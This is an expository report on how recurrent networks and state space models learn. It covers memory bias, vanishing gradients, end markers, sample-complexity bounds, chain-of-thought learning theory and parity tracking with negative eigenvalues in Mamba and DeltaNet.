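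Emami, Sahraee-Ardakan and colleagues (2021), in *Implicit Bias of Linear RNNs*, had found a bias towards short memory. They analysed a linear recurrent network as its number of state cells goes to infinity. In this limit, gradient descent with a small learning rate changes the network's outputs just as it would change those of a convolution with one weight per lag, where the lag is the number of steps since an input arrived. However, each weight moves at its own rate, in proportion to

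$$\rho_j = (\nu_C + \nu_F)\,\nu_W^{\,j} + j\,\nu_C\,\nu_F\,\nu_W^{\,j-1}$$

for lag $j$. Here $\nu_W$, $\nu_F$ and $\nu_C$ are the variances of the random starting values in the recurrent, input and output matrices. They take $\nu_W$ below 1 to keep the network stable, so $\rho_j$ eventually shrinks geometrically. With the values from their experiments ($\nu_W = 0.3$, the others 1), $\rho_0$ is 2 and $\rho_{10}$ is about 0.0002. The number of training steps needed to learn a lag grows exponentially with the lag.

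This bias helps when the task is to return the current input, because the weights on old inputs stay near zero, but it hurts when the task needs a long memory. When Emami and colleagues trained networks to reproduce an earlier input, the recurrent network's error rose with the delay, while an ordinary convolution's hardly changed. They also predicted a macaque's movements from recordings of 52 neurons. The recurrent network did better than the ordinary convolution with 4.5 minutes of data, but slightly worse with the full 51 minutes.

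*Learning Low Dimensional State Spaces with Overparameterized Recurrent Neural Nets* (2022), a follow-up to the 2022 work, disputes the short-memory account. Its theory for linear networks suggests that training favours solutions that use few dimensions of the state. Such solutions can hold information for a long time and still extrapolate. The two theories cover different cases, since the short-memory result requires an infinitely wide network.

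### How the examples and the learning rate change the outcome

The preference for low-dimensional solutions depends on the training examples. Slutzky, Alexander and colleagues (2024), in *The Implicit Bias of Structured State Space Models Can Be Poisoned*, prove that adding one correctly labelled sequence can destroy this preference. In their model, each of $d$ state cells multiplies its own content by a trained number $a_j$ at every step, and the output is the sum of the cells. An input from $k$ steps ago therefore has the weight $a_1^k + a_2^k + \dots + a_d^k$. In the system that generates the correct answers, this weight is 1 for every earlier input, so the right solution has one $a_j$ equal to 1 and all the others equal to 0.

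Suppose the only training example is a 1 followed by six zeros. From suitable starting values near zero, gradient descent finds the right solution, in which one $a_j$ grows to 1 while the others stay near 0. If we add a second, correctly labelled example with its 1 in the next-to-last place, it pushes every $a_j$ up by the same amount, so none grows much faster than the others early on. Training from the same starting values still reaches zero error, but with a wrong solution.

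Some wrong solutions fit both examples. With eight cells, one such solution sets seven of the $a_j$ to about 0.286 and the eighth to about −0.999. It gives an input from seven steps ago a weight of about −0.99 instead of 1.

In a simulation of this setting, adding such sequences raised the error from 0.0013 to 0.050, on a scale where a model that always outputs zero scores 1. In a less restricted setting, with several training sequences and trained input and output matrices, the error rose from 0.19 to 16.6. The theorem only guarantees that this happens for some set of starting values, and that set may be small. Most of the experiments also use starting values near zero, whereas modern state space models use values designed to preserve memory.

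Still, the result rules out one explanation of why training succeeds, namely that gradient descent always finds the simplest rule that fits the data, by some fixed measure of simplicity. If it did, adding a correctly labelled example that the rule already fits could not change the outcome, but Slutzky and colleagues show that it can.

The learning rate, which sets the size of each training update, matters too. Kamber and Parhi trained linear recurrent networks with 128 state cells to predict a simulated series from its past, using training lengths of 4, 8 and 16 steps. They used the same starting weights for every learning rate. They trained until the error was within about one ten-millionth of the lowest possible value, then tested the networks on sequences of 10,000 steps. They could compare the networks exactly with the best possible predictor for this kind of series, the Kalman predictor,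 because its formula is known.

Networks trained at learning rates of 0.016 and 0.017 stayed close to the Kalman predictor. At larger rates, training entered a regime known as the edge of stability, and every network failed on longer sequences. Their error either settled at a higher level or grew without limit.

For a single weight $w$ with loss $\tfrac{1}{2}\lambda w^2$, where $\lambda$ is the curvature, an update with learning rate $\eta$ turns $w$ into $(1 - \eta\lambda)w$. This moves $w$ towards the minimum only if $\lambda$ is below $2/\eta$, the edge of stability, so training with a large learning rate cannot settle where the loss curves sharply. In the failed runs, the largest curvature rose during training until it hovered around $2/\eta$. Larger learning rates therefore led to flatter minima.

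Among these runs, larger rates also led to recurrent matrices with larger eigenvalues, the factors by which repeated multiplication stretches the state. If the largest relevant eigenvalue is 1.01, its contribution grows by only 17% over 16 steps, but by a factor of about $10^{43}$ over 10,000 steps. It is an open question why flatter minima go with larger eigenvalues. Kamber and Parhi derive an exact formula for the curvature at every perfect fit, but they only conjecture the link between flatness and eigenvalues.

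Many researchers associate large learning rates and flat minima with better generalisation, and Anil and colleagues reported in 2022 that large rates helped transformers on longer inputs. The new result suggests the opposite for linear recurrent networks. It also qualifies the explanation in *Understanding and Improving Length Generalization in Recurrent Models* (2025), which attributes failures on longer inputs to hidden states that training never explored. Here the training length, data and starting weights were the same, and changing the learning rate was enough to make a network fail on longer inputs.

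How far this carries over to large models is unclear. Kamber and Parhi also tested published Mamba language models, trained on sequences of 2,048 tokens (words or pieces of words), on texts of 131,072 tokens. Predictions got worse beyond the training length for every size of Mamba-1 and Mamba-2. For Mamba-3, perplexity (a measure of prediction error) was 8% to 12% higher late in the text, too small a rise to separate confidently from noise. Kamber and Parhi did not vary the learning rate of these models.

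### Vanishing gradients

Long training sequences do not ensure that a network learns long-range rules, because gradient descent gives distant inputs very little influence. The gradient at step $t$ for an error at step $n$ is a product with one factor per intervening step:

$$\nabla_{h_t} L = J_{t+1}^\top J_{t+2}^\top \cdots J_n^\top\, \nabla_{h_n} L$$

The matrix $J_i$ describes how a small change in one hidden state affects the next. For the simple tanh network it is $\mathrm{diag}(1 - h_i^2)\,W$. If the state is a single number and each step multiplies the gradient by 0.9, the gradient shrinks to about 35% of its original size after 10 steps and about 0.003% after 100, which is known as the vanishing gradient problem. If each step multiplies the gradient by 1.1, it explodes, growing almost 14,000-fold over 100 steps.

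Weight sharing adds the contributions of all the steps together, so the large ones from nearby steps can outweigh the tiny ones from distant steps. A network trained on sequences of 1,000 items may in effect have learned only from connections spanning a few dozen. It can then settle on a rule that uses only recent inputs, even though the training data contain evidence against it. According to Livi (2026), in *Anti-Collapse Dynamics and the Emergence of Multi-Time-Scale Learning*, if the influence of a past input fades exponentially with its lag, the data needed to learn the connection also grow exponentially with the lag. They grow only polynomially if the influence fades more slowly, as a power of the lag.

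The LSTM has a direct path for the gradient. Its memory follows the rule

$$c_t = f_t \odot c_{t-1} + i_t \odot \tilde c_t$$

where $\odot$ multiplies entry by entry, $f_t$ is the forget gate, $i_t$ is the gate that controls writing, and $\tilde c_t$ is the new content. Along this path, each step multiplies the gradient by $f_t$. As *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) explains, a forget gate close to 1 lets the gradient pass through many steps without decaying. At 0.999, about 90% is left after 100 steps.

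However, the network has to learn when to hold its gates near 1. Fan, Manolache and van Gemert (2026), in *The RNN Homunculus*, point out that the gradient for an early gate has to pass through the same long product. For a GRU whose gate $z_t$ sets how much of the old state to keep, it is

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial z_t} = \nabla_{h_t} L \odot (h_{t-1} - \tilde h_t)$$

where $\tilde h_t$ is the proposed new state. If $\nabla_{h_t} L$ has vanished, the gate receives almost no training signal.

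One test used sequences with one informative symbol at each end and meaningless symbols in between. The informative symbols came from one of two pairs, and the network had to report which pair it was and whether the two symbols were equal. As the sequences got longer, the accuracy of GRUs and LSTMs fell to about 50%, which is what a network would score by identifying the pair from the last symbol and guessing whether the two symbols were equal.

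Fan and colleagues then changed a fifth of the training sequences so that both informative symbols were among the last ten, leaving the total length and the labelling rule unchanged. After this change, GRUs and LSTMs scored about 90% or more on test sequences that still had the symbols at opposite ends. A simple recurrent network stayed near 50% on long sequences, even with a larger state.

Measurements of the gradient fit this explanation. In one GRU run on a two-label version of the task, with length 100 and only long-range examples, the largest gradient at early positions was about $10^{-12}$. In a successful run with short-range examples included, it was between $10^{-4}$ and $10^{-3}$. When only one pair of symbols had short-range examples, accuracy on the other pair also rose, to about 70–85% on longer sequences.

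Weight sharing works here much as the textbooks describe. The network learns over short distances when to keep its memory, and the same gates then keep it over long ones. But the network needed suitable examples to do so, and the test sequences were no longer than the training sequences. Mamba and xLSTM, a recent extension of the LSTM, kept mean accuracies above 80% on the two-label version with long-range examples alone, and Fan and colleagues could not explain why.

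### Learning where sequences end

The training objective can favour a rule that stops working after $T$. Training sequences for a model that generates text usually finish with a special end marker, which the model learns to predict like any other symbol so that it can end its own output. If all the training sequences end by position 116, tracking position helps to predict the marker. Newman, Hewitt and colleagues (2020), in *The EOS Decision and Length Extrapolation*, tested how this affects the rest of the model's behaviour by training otherwise identical models with and without end markers.

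Their first task used strings of two types of brackets, nested to a limited depth. To close brackets correctly, a model has to track which ones are open, but not how far into the string it is. They trained LSTMs until they closed brackets perfectly at the training lengths, then tested them on strings about ten times as long. The score was how often a model strongly favoured the correct closing bracket, averaged over the distances between opening and closing brackets.

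| Depth limit | Training lengths | Test lengths | With end marker | Without end marker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 88–116 | 950–1,050 | 0.60 | 0.86 |
| 6 | 184–228 | 1,840–2,280 | 0.68 | 0.98 |
| 8 | 328–396 | 3,280–3,960 | 0.68 | 0.96 |

The reason may lie in the hidden states, which in both kinds of model formed clusters according to which brackets were open. In models trained with the end marker, these clusters were elongated, and the state moved along them as the string went on. On longer strings, the state ran past the ends of the clusters and no longer moved between clusters properly. Tracking position helped with one part of the training objective but harmed another part that did not need it.

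Newman and colleagues also used SCAN, a set of artificial commands that a model has to translate into sequences of actions. They trained models on outputs of up to 22 actions and tested them on longer ones, forcing every output to the correct length so that only its content counted. LSTMs trained with the end marker got 18% of the sequences exactly right, compared with 61% for those trained without it. For transformers the gap was much smaller, at 53% with the marker and 58% without. Once an LSTM trained with the marker gave the marker the highest probability, the model's hidden state tended to stay where it was, even when the experimenters made the model continue.

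In German-to-English translation, leaving out the marker made no consistent difference. Newman and colleagues suspect that real sentences contain many other clues to their length. A model trained without the marker has no way to stop by itself. For the bracket task, a simple classifier that read the hidden state could be added afterwards, and it identified where a string could end with 92% to 100% accuracy on the longer strings.

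Later work on transformers traced much of the problem to position encodings. *The Devil is in the Detail* (2021) reports that transformers with absolute position encodings had near-zero accuracy on longer outputs when they had to predict the end marker. With encodings based on relative distance, transformers trained with the marker did better than models trained without it and given the correct output length. The paper adds that these encodings do not fully solve the problem of longer sequences.

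*Long-Short Alignment for Effective Long-Context Modeling in LLMs* (2025) uses two artificial tasks to isolate the difficulty of tracking length. Models trained to predict the mean of a sequence of numbers generalised well to longer sequences, but models trained to predict its length made increasingly large errors as the sequences grew. Longer sequences have means in the same range as the training sequences, but their lengths never occurred as answers in training.

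## Whether sharing weights reduces the data needed

The second textbook claim is that sharing weights lets a network learn from far fewer examples. The usual argument is that there are fewer weights to estimate. Du, Wang and colleagues (2018), in *How Many Samples are Needed*, describe the claim as a widespread belief about both convolutional and recurrent networks. Theory supports it less firmly for recurrent networks, because the range of functions they can compute may grow with input length even when the number of weights is fixed.

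### Sample complexity and VC dimension

Sample complexity is the number of training examples a learner needs to reach a given accuracy. Theorems about it usually assume that training and test examples come from the same source, and they require the learner to succeed whatever that source is. They therefore don't apply to the first textbook claim, which is about sequences longer than any in training. In the theorems below, training and test sequences both have length $T$ unless stated otherwise.

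How much data a learner needs depends on its model class, the set of functions that a design can compute with different weights. A standard measure of the size of a class is its VC (Vapnik–Chervonenkis) dimension, the largest number of inputs that the class can label in every possible way. For example, the class of rules that label every number above some threshold "yes" and all others "no" has a VC dimension of 1. The threshold can be set to give a single number, such as 3, either label, but for any two numbers, such as 3 and 7, no threshold labels the smaller "yes" and the larger "no".

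If a class can label a set of inputs in every possible way, knowing the labels of some of them reveals nothing about the others. A large VC dimension therefore means that the learner may need many examples. Suppose the class has VC dimension $d$ and contains the correct function. As Hanneke, Mehalel and Moran (2026), in *Sample Complexity of Autoregressive Reasoning*, recall, the number of examples needed for an error of at most $\varepsilon$ with probability at least $1 - \delta$ is then of order

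$$\frac{d + \log(1/\delta)}{\varepsilon}$$

Labelling $d$ inputs in every possible way takes $2^d$ different functions. A class of $N$ functions therefore has a VC dimension of at most $\log_2 N$.

### Capacity that grows while the weights do not

For recurrent networks with $w$ weights, Koiran and Sontag (1998), in *Vapnik-Chervonenkis dimension of recurrent neural networks*, derived bounds that depend on the activation function, the nonlinear function each unit applies. Leaving out constant factors, the bounds are:

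| Activation function | VC dimension at least | VC dimension at most |
|---|---|---|
| Nonlinear polynomial | $wT$ | $wT$ |
| Piecewise polynomial | $wT$ | $w^2T$ |
| Sigmoid, such as tanh | $wT$ | $w^4T^2$ |
| Threshold (outputs 0 or 1) | $w\log(T/w)$ | the smaller of $wT\log(wT)$ and $w^2 + w\log(wT)$ |

In an earlier technical report, Koiran and Sontag (1996) contrast recurrent networks with feedforward networks, whose bounds depend on $w$ alone. Sharing keeps a recurrent network at $w$ weights instead of $wT$, but a recurrent sigmoid network may still need a number of examples proportional to $wT$ in the worst case.

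A recurrent model's capacity can grow with input length even when the model repeats the same step throughout and has only one trained parameter. In a toy example, the state is a number between 0 and 1, written in binary, and training chooses only its starting value. At each step the model doubles the state, which moves every digit one place to the left, and removes the digit that crosses the point. The input is all 0s except for a single 1, and the answer is the digit removed at the step where the 1 appears. If the state starts at 0.1011, the inputs 1000, 0100, 0010 and 0001 get the answers 1, 0, 1 and 1. Other starting values give every other combination of answers. There are $T$ such inputs of length $T$, so the VC dimension is at least $T$.

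This trick needs a state that can hold a long string of digits. A threshold unit holds only a 0 or a 1, which fits the much slower growth in the last row of the table. Ignoring constants, with 100 weights and inputs of length 10,000, the lower and upper bounds for threshold networks are about 660 and 12,000, while the lower bound for sigmoid networks is 1,000,000.

The number of examples needed also grows slowly with input length $T$ for some linear models. An ordinary perceptron gives each position its own weight and outputs the sign of the weighted sum, so it needs a number of examples proportional to $T$. In *Sample Complexity for Learning Recurrent Perceptron Mappings*, DasGupta and Sontag study a version whose weights follow a linear recurrence of order $n$. After the first $n$ positions, each weight is a fixed linear combination of the $n$ weights before it, as in the impulse response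 of a linear recurrent model. They prove that the VC dimension grows roughly as $n\log(T/n)$ on long inputs. For $n = 4$ and $T = 10{,}000$, this is about 45, compared with 10,000 for the ordinary perceptron.

That is a large saving of the kind the textbooks describe. The number of examples needed is still generally larger than the number of parameters, which DasGupta and Sontag call "perhaps surprising".

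### Noise and finite precision

The toy model stops working if its state is slightly noisy, because every doubling also doubles the error. Fathollah Pour and Ashtiani (2023), in *On the Role of Noise in the Sample Complexity of Learning*, prove that noise has a dramatic effect on sigmoid recurrent networks in general. Here $T$ is again the length of the input. Without noise, the sample complexity is at least of order $wT$. If every neuron's output receives independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$, and the prediction is the average over that noise, it falls to about

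$$w \log(T/\sigma)$$

Earlier proofs unfolded the network into $T$ layers and allowed each layer to compute a different function. This ignores the weight sharing, so the bounds grow at least in proportion to $T$. Fathollah Pour and Ashtiani instead cover the class of step functions with a finite list, chosen so that every function in the class behaves almost like one on the list. Noise keeps the list short because it makes step functions with slightly different weights produce overlapping distributions of outputs.

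Small differences can add up over $T$ steps, so each step has to match to within about $1/T$ of the total error allowed. The list therefore needs roughly $(T/\sigma)^w$ entries, and the logarithm of its length gives the bound. A single entry covers all $T$ steps because they share one function. If every step could have its own function, the list would need every combination of entries, and the logarithm of its length would be $T$ times as large.

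Fathollah Pour and Ashtiani argue that the logarithmic bound is more realistic for actual computers. If $\sigma$ is smaller than the machine's rounding error, the noisy and noiseless networks are effectively the same, and a tiny $\sigma$ adds little to the bound because it appears inside the logarithm. For $\sigma = 10^{-10}$, increasing the length from 1,000 to 10,000 raises $\log(T/\sigma)$ by only 8%.

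This part of the argument is informal, since rounding errors are not independent Gaussian noise. Counting the possible networks leads to a similar conclusion without assuming any noise. If each of the $w$ weights has 32 bits, there are at most $2^{32w}$ possible networks, so the VC dimension is at most $32w$ at any input length. The linear growth that Koiran and Sontag found therefore depends on weights with ever more digits. For the simple recurrent layer with 24,704 weights, the limit is 790,528.

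That limit is still far too high to predict how much data a real task needs. VC dimension does not depend on how the data are distributed, as Cheng, Huang and Ma (2024) point out in *Generalization and Risk Bounds for Recurrent Neural Networks*. They and others use measures that do, along with limits on the size of the weights.

Chen, Li and Zhao (2019), in *On Generalization Bounds of a Family of Recurrent Neural Networks*, bound the gap between a recurrent network's error on its training data and its error on new data. Their bound depends on the most that the recurrent matrix can stretch any vector. The bound hardly depends on the sequence length $T$ if this factor is below 1, but grows with the square root of $T$ if it is above 1, in which case keeping the bound constant takes a number of examples proportional to $T$. However, a matrix that shrinks every vector also makes the hidden state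 fade, which shortens the network's memory and limits what it can represent. *Length independent generalization bounds for deep SSM architectures* (2024) proves a bound that doesn't depend on length for deep state space models that meet a stability condition.

### One predictor at every generation step

A language model generates text by predicting the next token, adding it to the text and applying the same predictor to the longer text. In *A Theory of Learning with Autoregressive Chain of Thought*, Joshi, Vardi and colleagues (2025) study how the data needed depends on the number of tokens generated. They call this number $T$, but this report uses $G$ because it is not the input length. The last token is the answer and the earlier ones are the chain of thought. Their bounds on sample complexity hold for prompts of any length.

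A time-invariant model uses one predictor at every step, while a time-dependent model has a separate predictor for each step. Suppose that there are $G$ steps, that tokens are 0 or 1, that the predictors come from a class of VC dimension $d$, and that the training data include the whole chain of thought. One shared predictor then needs about $d\log G$ examples, ignoring the dependence on accuracy, whereas separate predictors need a number proportional to $G$.

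In $m$ training chains of $G$ tokens each, there are only $mG$ places where the predictor outputs a token. A class of VC dimension $d$ can label that many inputs in at most about $(emG/d)^d$ ways, where $e \approx 2.718$. The number of examples needed depends on the logarithm of this count, so it grows only logarithmically with $G$.

If the training data contain only prompts and final answers, much of the benefit can disappear. The learner does not see the intermediate tokens that led to the answer, so the proof must allow for up to $2^G$ continuations of each prompt, and the bound rises to $dG$. Joshi and colleagues prove that some classes need this many examples, even with one shared predictor. In their construction, any learner with fewer than $dG/2$ examples will, for some correct predictor in the class, have an error of at least 25% with probability at least 0.8. For a finite class of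 predictors, the bound is the logarithm of the class's size for any $G$, which is the same kind of saving as with 32-bit weights.

Later work closed most of the remaining gaps. Hanneke and colleagues removed the $\log G$ when the learner sees the chain. They also proved that when the learner sees only final answers, the number of examples needed can grow at essentially any rate between constant and linear, depending on the class. Li (2026), in *The Optimal Sample Complexity of Learning Autoregressive Chain-of-Thought*, then showed that learning to produce an entire chain takes no more examples than learning to predict one token, up to a constant factor. This holds even if a single wrong token makes the whole chain count as wrong.

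Li considers a single labelling rule applied separately to every item in a list, as a per-step layer does. Li proves that learning to label every item in the list correctly takes no more labelled lists than the number of labelled items needed to learn the rule for one item.

These optimal results do not describe ordinary training. Li's learner has to build an enormous graph for every new prompt. Altabaa, Lafferty and Montasser (2026), in *Optimal Autoregressive Chain-of-Thought Learning via Bagging*, reach the optimal rate for binary tokens with a much simpler method, which trains several predictors on random resamples of the data and takes a vote of their predictions for each token. For chains of 1,000 tokens and 95% confidence, 16 predictors are enough. Voting helps because most predictors are right at each step, even if different ones are wrong at different steps. A single predictor that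 fits all the training chains can still need the extra factor of $\log G$.

A recurrent network trained only on the final answer for each sequence resembles Joshi and colleagues' learner without the chain of thought. It uses the same weights at every step, but the data don't show what its intermediate states should be.

### A comparison with and without sharing

For convolutional networks, theory allows a more direct test of weight sharing. In *Role of Locality and Weight Sharing in Image-Based Tasks*, Lahoti, Karp and colleagues (2024) devised a task in which the input consists of $p$ patches of $s$ numbers each. One patch, chosen at random, contains a fixed pattern or its negative, and the whole input is noisy. The network has to distinguish the pattern from its negative.

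They compared three networks with $p$ hidden units:

| Network | What each unit sees | Examples needed | With 20 patches of 100 numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | The whole input | at least $p^2s$ | 40,000 |
| Locally connected | One patch, with its own weights | at least $ps$ | 2,000 |
| Convolutional | One patch, with shared weights | at most $p + s$ | 120 |

These figures leave out constants, logarithms and the noise level. The last two networks differ only in whether the units share weights. The network without sharing has to learn the pattern separately in every patch.

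The comparison depends on the training method as well as the architecture. Lahoti and colleagues prove their result for gradient descent and similar methods, but an unrestricted method could train the fully connected network to imitate the convolutional one with no more data. The task also suits weight sharing perfectly, since the pattern is the same wherever it appears.

### How many sequences trained networks needed

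Ebrahimi and colleagues measured how much data recurrent networks and transformers need, using more than 200,000 training runs. In their main task, modular addition, the model reads numbers from 0 to $m - 1$ and has to find the remainder when their sum is divided by $m$. They tried values of $m$ up to 100, including $m = 2$, which is parity. In a second task, each item was one of the 120 ways to rearrange five objects, and the model had to find the combined effect of the rearrangements in the sequence, which depends on their order.

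The experiments used three kinds of training target. For the sequence 2, 1, 0, 3, 4 with $m = 5$, the running totals modulo $m$ are 2, 3, 3, 1, 0.

- With outcome supervision, the model receives only the final answer, 0.
- With chain-of-thought supervision, it reads the whole sequence and then writes out all five totals.
- With aligned chain-of-thought supervision, it gives each total as soon as it has read the matching item.

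The main comparison was between a six-layer transformer, a one-layer LSTM and a dense linear recurrent model. In the dense model, the current input $x_t$ determines a full matrix that multiplies the state, $h_t = A_{x_t}h_{t-1}$. The data needed in each setting was measured as the smallest training set, up to 16 million sequences, with which at least one of 15 runs learned the task. The runs combined three learning rates with five random seeds. The results therefore describe the best run, and a typical run may need more data.

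For parity, with training lengths spread evenly from 2 up to a maximum, the smallest training sets were:

| Model and target | Up to 5 digits | Up to 10 | Up to 20 | Up to 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer, outcome | 37 | 549 | not learned | not learned |
| Transformer, chain-of-thought | 36 | 198 | 744 | about 1,000 |
| Transformer, aligned | 27 | 313 | about 2,000 | 11,700 |
| LSTM, outcome | 16 | 21 | 64 | 54 |
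| LSTM, chain-of-thought | 45 | 692 | 13,400 | 37,100 |
| LSTM, aligned | 4 | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| Dense linear, outcome | 6 | 27 | 38 | 70 |
| Dense linear, aligned | 3 | 2 | 2 | 1 |

The recurrent models learned parity on up to 30 digits from only one or two strings when they were given a target at every step. One long string can contain all four combinations of current parity and next digit that the rule covers.

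When every training string had 20 digits and the target was only the final answer, the LSTM needed 252 of the 1,048,576 possible strings and the dense model needed 33. Both are tiny fractions of the total, as the textbook claim predicts. The transformer did not learn the task even from nearly all of the strings, but it also shares its weights, so it is not an example of the textbook's network with separate weights. The recurrent models differ from the transformer in having a step that they must repeat.

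Using longer sequences could also reduce the number needed. With aligned targets and $m = 5$, the LSTM needed 153 sequences when the maximum length was 5 and 47 when it was 30. This is consistent with shared weights receiving a gradient contribution from every step. At $m = 100$, however, the LSTM's requirement rose from 13,300 to 28,500 over the same range of maximum lengths, while the dense model's fell from 16,100 to about 6,000.

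### The sharing factor

To test whether a model reuses what it learns at one length when it handles another, Ebrahimi and colleagues defined a sharing factor:

$$\kappa = \frac{N_2 + N_3 + \dots + N_L}{N_{\text{joint}}}$$

$N_n$ is the size of the smallest training set needed for a model that handles only sequences of length $n$, and $N_{\text{joint}}$ is the size of the smallest needed for one model that handles all lengths from 2 to $L$. The ratio $\sum_{n=2}^{L} N_n / N_{\text{joint}}$ compares the two approaches. A ratio well above 1 means that examples of one length help with others. A ratio near 1 suggests that the model learns each length separately. If the ratio is below 1, training a separate model for each length would take less data in total.

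For addition with $m = 5$ and lengths up to 10, the LSTM and the dense model had sharing factors far above 1 with outcome and aligned supervision. The transformer's was around 1 or lower with all three kinds of target. Its lowest value, 0.28, was with chain-of-thought supervision, even though it needed the least data in that format. Mamba, whose recurrent step also has difficulty with state tracking, had slightly higher sharing factors than the transformer with outcome and aligned supervision, but far lower ones than the other two recurrent models. Its sharing factor was also low with chain-of-thought supervision. The pattern was similar on the rearrangement task and for transformers with the more recent Llama 3 and Pythia designs.

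The factor can fall below 1 without any interference between lengths if some lengths need more examples than others. Suppose one length needs 100 examples and another needs 900. An even mixture must contain 1,800 to supply enough of the harder length, which gives a factor of 0.56 even if the model learns the two independently. Uneven difficulty does not seem to explain the transformer's factor of 0.28, though. With chain-of-thought supervision, it needed 33 sequences for length 5 alone and 30 for length 10 alone. At about that rate, nine separate models would need roughly 300 sequences in total, but one model for all nine lengths needed about 1,100, possibly because the item needed for each new total is always the same distance back when all sequences have the same length, whereas mixing lengths changes that distance.

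Chain-of-thought supervision also removed the recurrent models' advantage, lowering their sharing factors to about 1. The recurrent step is as repeatable as before, but the models must now read the entire sequence before writing the first total, so the hidden state has to hold all the items instead of one running total. Ebrahimi and colleagues attribute the loss to this demand on memory.

Another experiment filled the training set with the shortest strings first and added longer ones only when those ran out. To learn parity on up to 10 digits, the transformer with chain-of-thought supervision needed 824 strings. Only about 816 binary strings of 2 to 9 digits were available for training (1,020 exist, and a fifth were held back for validation), which implies that the transformer succeeded only once the training set included 10-digit strings. The LSTM with outcome supervision needed 9 strings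 for the same task, none longer than three digits, and 13 for parity on up to 20 digits, none longer than four.

Sharing across lengths was also associated with accuracy beyond the training range. Ebrahimi and colleagues tested models on sequences twice as long as the maximum in training, scoring them from 0 for chance to 1 for perfect. Transformers scored between 0 and 0.04 in every setting. With aligned supervision, the dense model scored close to 1 throughout, and so did the LSTM, except in some settings with large $m$ and the shortest strings first. With chain-of-thought supervision, neither recurrent model scored above 0.18.

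With outcome supervision, the results depended heavily on the mix of lengths in training. On addition with $m = 5$, an LSTM trained only on sequences of 10 numbers scored 0.01 on sequences of 20, while one trained on lengths from 2 to 10 scored 0.93. Both had learned the task at their training lengths. Training on varied lengths did not always work, however. On parity, an LSTM trained on up to 20 digits scored 1.00 at 40 digits, but one trained on up to 30 scored 0.02 at 60.

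## Which rules a repeated step can carry out

The textbook inference assumes that some setting of a model's weights carries out the task's rule. Whether such a setting exists depends on what the model's step function can compute when it is repeated indefinitely. Some widely used designs cannot represent parity at every length, whatever data they train on.

### Finite automata

The ideal case is the finite automaton, a machine with a fixed number of states and a table that gives the next state for each current state and input symbol. For parity, the states are "even" and "odd", and the table's four entries are the four cases of the two-line rule. The sets of strings that finite automata can recognise are called regular languages.

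A simple recurrent network can reproduce any such table. *On the Computational Power of RNNs* (2019) proves this using one hidden unit for each combination of state and symbol, where each unit outputs its weighted sum if that is positive and 0 otherwise. For parity, four units are enough. Let unit $(p, d)$ come on when the parity before the current digit was $p$ and the current digit is $d$:

$$u_{p,d} = \max(0,\; [\text{parity so far} = p] + [x_t = d] - 1)$$

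Each square bracket is 1 if the statement inside it is true and 0 if it is false. The network finds the parity so far by adding the previous values of hidden units (0, 1) and (1, 0). The parity is odd if either unit was on, and even otherwise. If unit (0, 0) is on at the start, the string 1, 0, 1, 1 turns on (0, 1), (1, 0), (1, 1) and (0, 1) in turn, which gives the correct answers 1, 1, 0, 1. All values are exactly 0 or 1, so no error builds up and the network is right on strings of any length.

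The same work proves the converse. A computer stores each number in the hidden state with finite precision, so the state has only finitely many possible values and the network is a finite automaton. With 128 numbers of 32 bits each, it could have up to $2^{4096}$ states. This limit is too high to matter for parity, but it means that no such network can carry out a rule that needs unlimited memory.

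### Why a non-negative transition cannot alternate

Linear recurrent models such as Mamba leave out the nonlinearity in the step. In the simplest kind, the cells of the state do not mix, and each one follows

$$h_t = a(x_t)\,h_{t-1} + b(x_t)$$

where the current input sets both the multiplier $a$ and the added term $b$. In Mamba, $a$ always lies between 0 and 1.

On an unending run of 1s, $a$ and $b$ stay constant. Subtracting the equation for one step from the equation for the next gives

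$$h_{k+1} - h_k = a\,(h_k - h_{k-1}) = a^k\,(h_1 - h_0)$$

If $a$ is not negative, every change has the same sign as the first, or is zero, so the state can only settle or grow steadily in one direction. With $a = 0.5$, $b = 1$ and a starting state of 0, the state runs through 1, 1.5, 1.75 and 1.875 towards 2. In 32-bit arithmetic it reaches exactly 2 after 25 steps and stays there. The output is a fixed function of the state, so the model's output is the same for every longer run of 1s, while the correct answer keeps alternating.

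With $a = 1$ and $b = 1$ the state counts the 1s, and the output layer would have to compute whether the count is odd. Grazzi, Siems and colleagues (2024), in *Unlocking State-Tracking in Linear RNNs Through Negative Eigenvalues*, point out that the count needs more bits as the string gets longer, and that a function that flips at every whole number is hard to learn. In 32-bit floating-point arithmetic the count stops at 16,777,216, because adding 1 no longer changes it.

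Extra layers do not help, because once the first layer's state stops changing, the second layer receives a constant input and the same argument applies. Sarrof and colleagues proved the result in 2024 for models whose cells do not mix. Grazzi and colleagues extended it to models with full transition matrices, as long as every eigenvalue is real and non-negative.

A negative multiplier solves the problem. With $a(1) = -1$, $b(1) = 1$, $a(0) = 1$ and $b(0) = 0$, reading a 1 turns $h$ into $1 - h$, and reading a 0 leaves $h$ unchanged. A single linear cell therefore implements the two-state automaton.

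Grazzi and colleagues made this possible in Mamba by replacing each multiplier $s$ with $2s - 1$, which stretches its range from [0, 1] to [−1, 1]. The change adds no parameters and no computation. They made a similar change to DeltaNet, a linear recurrent model whose transition matrix is $I - \beta k k^\top$, where the input determines the number $\beta$ and the unit vector $k$. Doubling $\beta$ allows one eigenvalue to reach −1. They trained each model on sequences of 3 to 40 items and tested it on lengths from 40 to 256. On their scale, 0 is guessing and 1 is perfect, and these are the best of three runs:

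| Model | Parity | Modular arithmetic |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 0.022 | 0.031 |
| Mamba, range [0, 1] | 0.000 | 0.095 |
| Mamba, range [−1, 1] | 1.000 | 0.241 |
| DeltaNet, range [0, 1] | 0.017 | 0.314 |
| DeltaNet, range [−1, 1] | 1.000 | 0.971 |
| sLSTM (nonlinear) | 1.000 | 0.787 |

Negative eigenvalues let both models solve parity, but Mamba still scored low on modular arithmetic. Counting modulo 3 requires a state that cycles through three values. Grazzi and colleagues prove that if all the eigenvalues are real, a layer that keeps reading the same symbol eventually alternates between at most two values. A cycle of three needs something like a rotation by 120 degrees, which has complex eigenvalues. Cells that do not mix cannot produce this rotation. A DeltaNet transition with $\beta$ doubled can be a reflection, and two reflections in a row make a rotation.

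### Tracking five objects

Suppose a ball is under the first of five cups. If someone swaps the cups in positions 1 and 2, then those in positions 2 and 3, the ball ends up in position 3. If the same swaps are made in the opposite order, it ends up in position 2. A model that tracks rearrangements therefore has to take their order into account, which modular addition does not require. Five objects have only 120 arrangements, so a finite automaton can track them, and so can a simple recurrent network.

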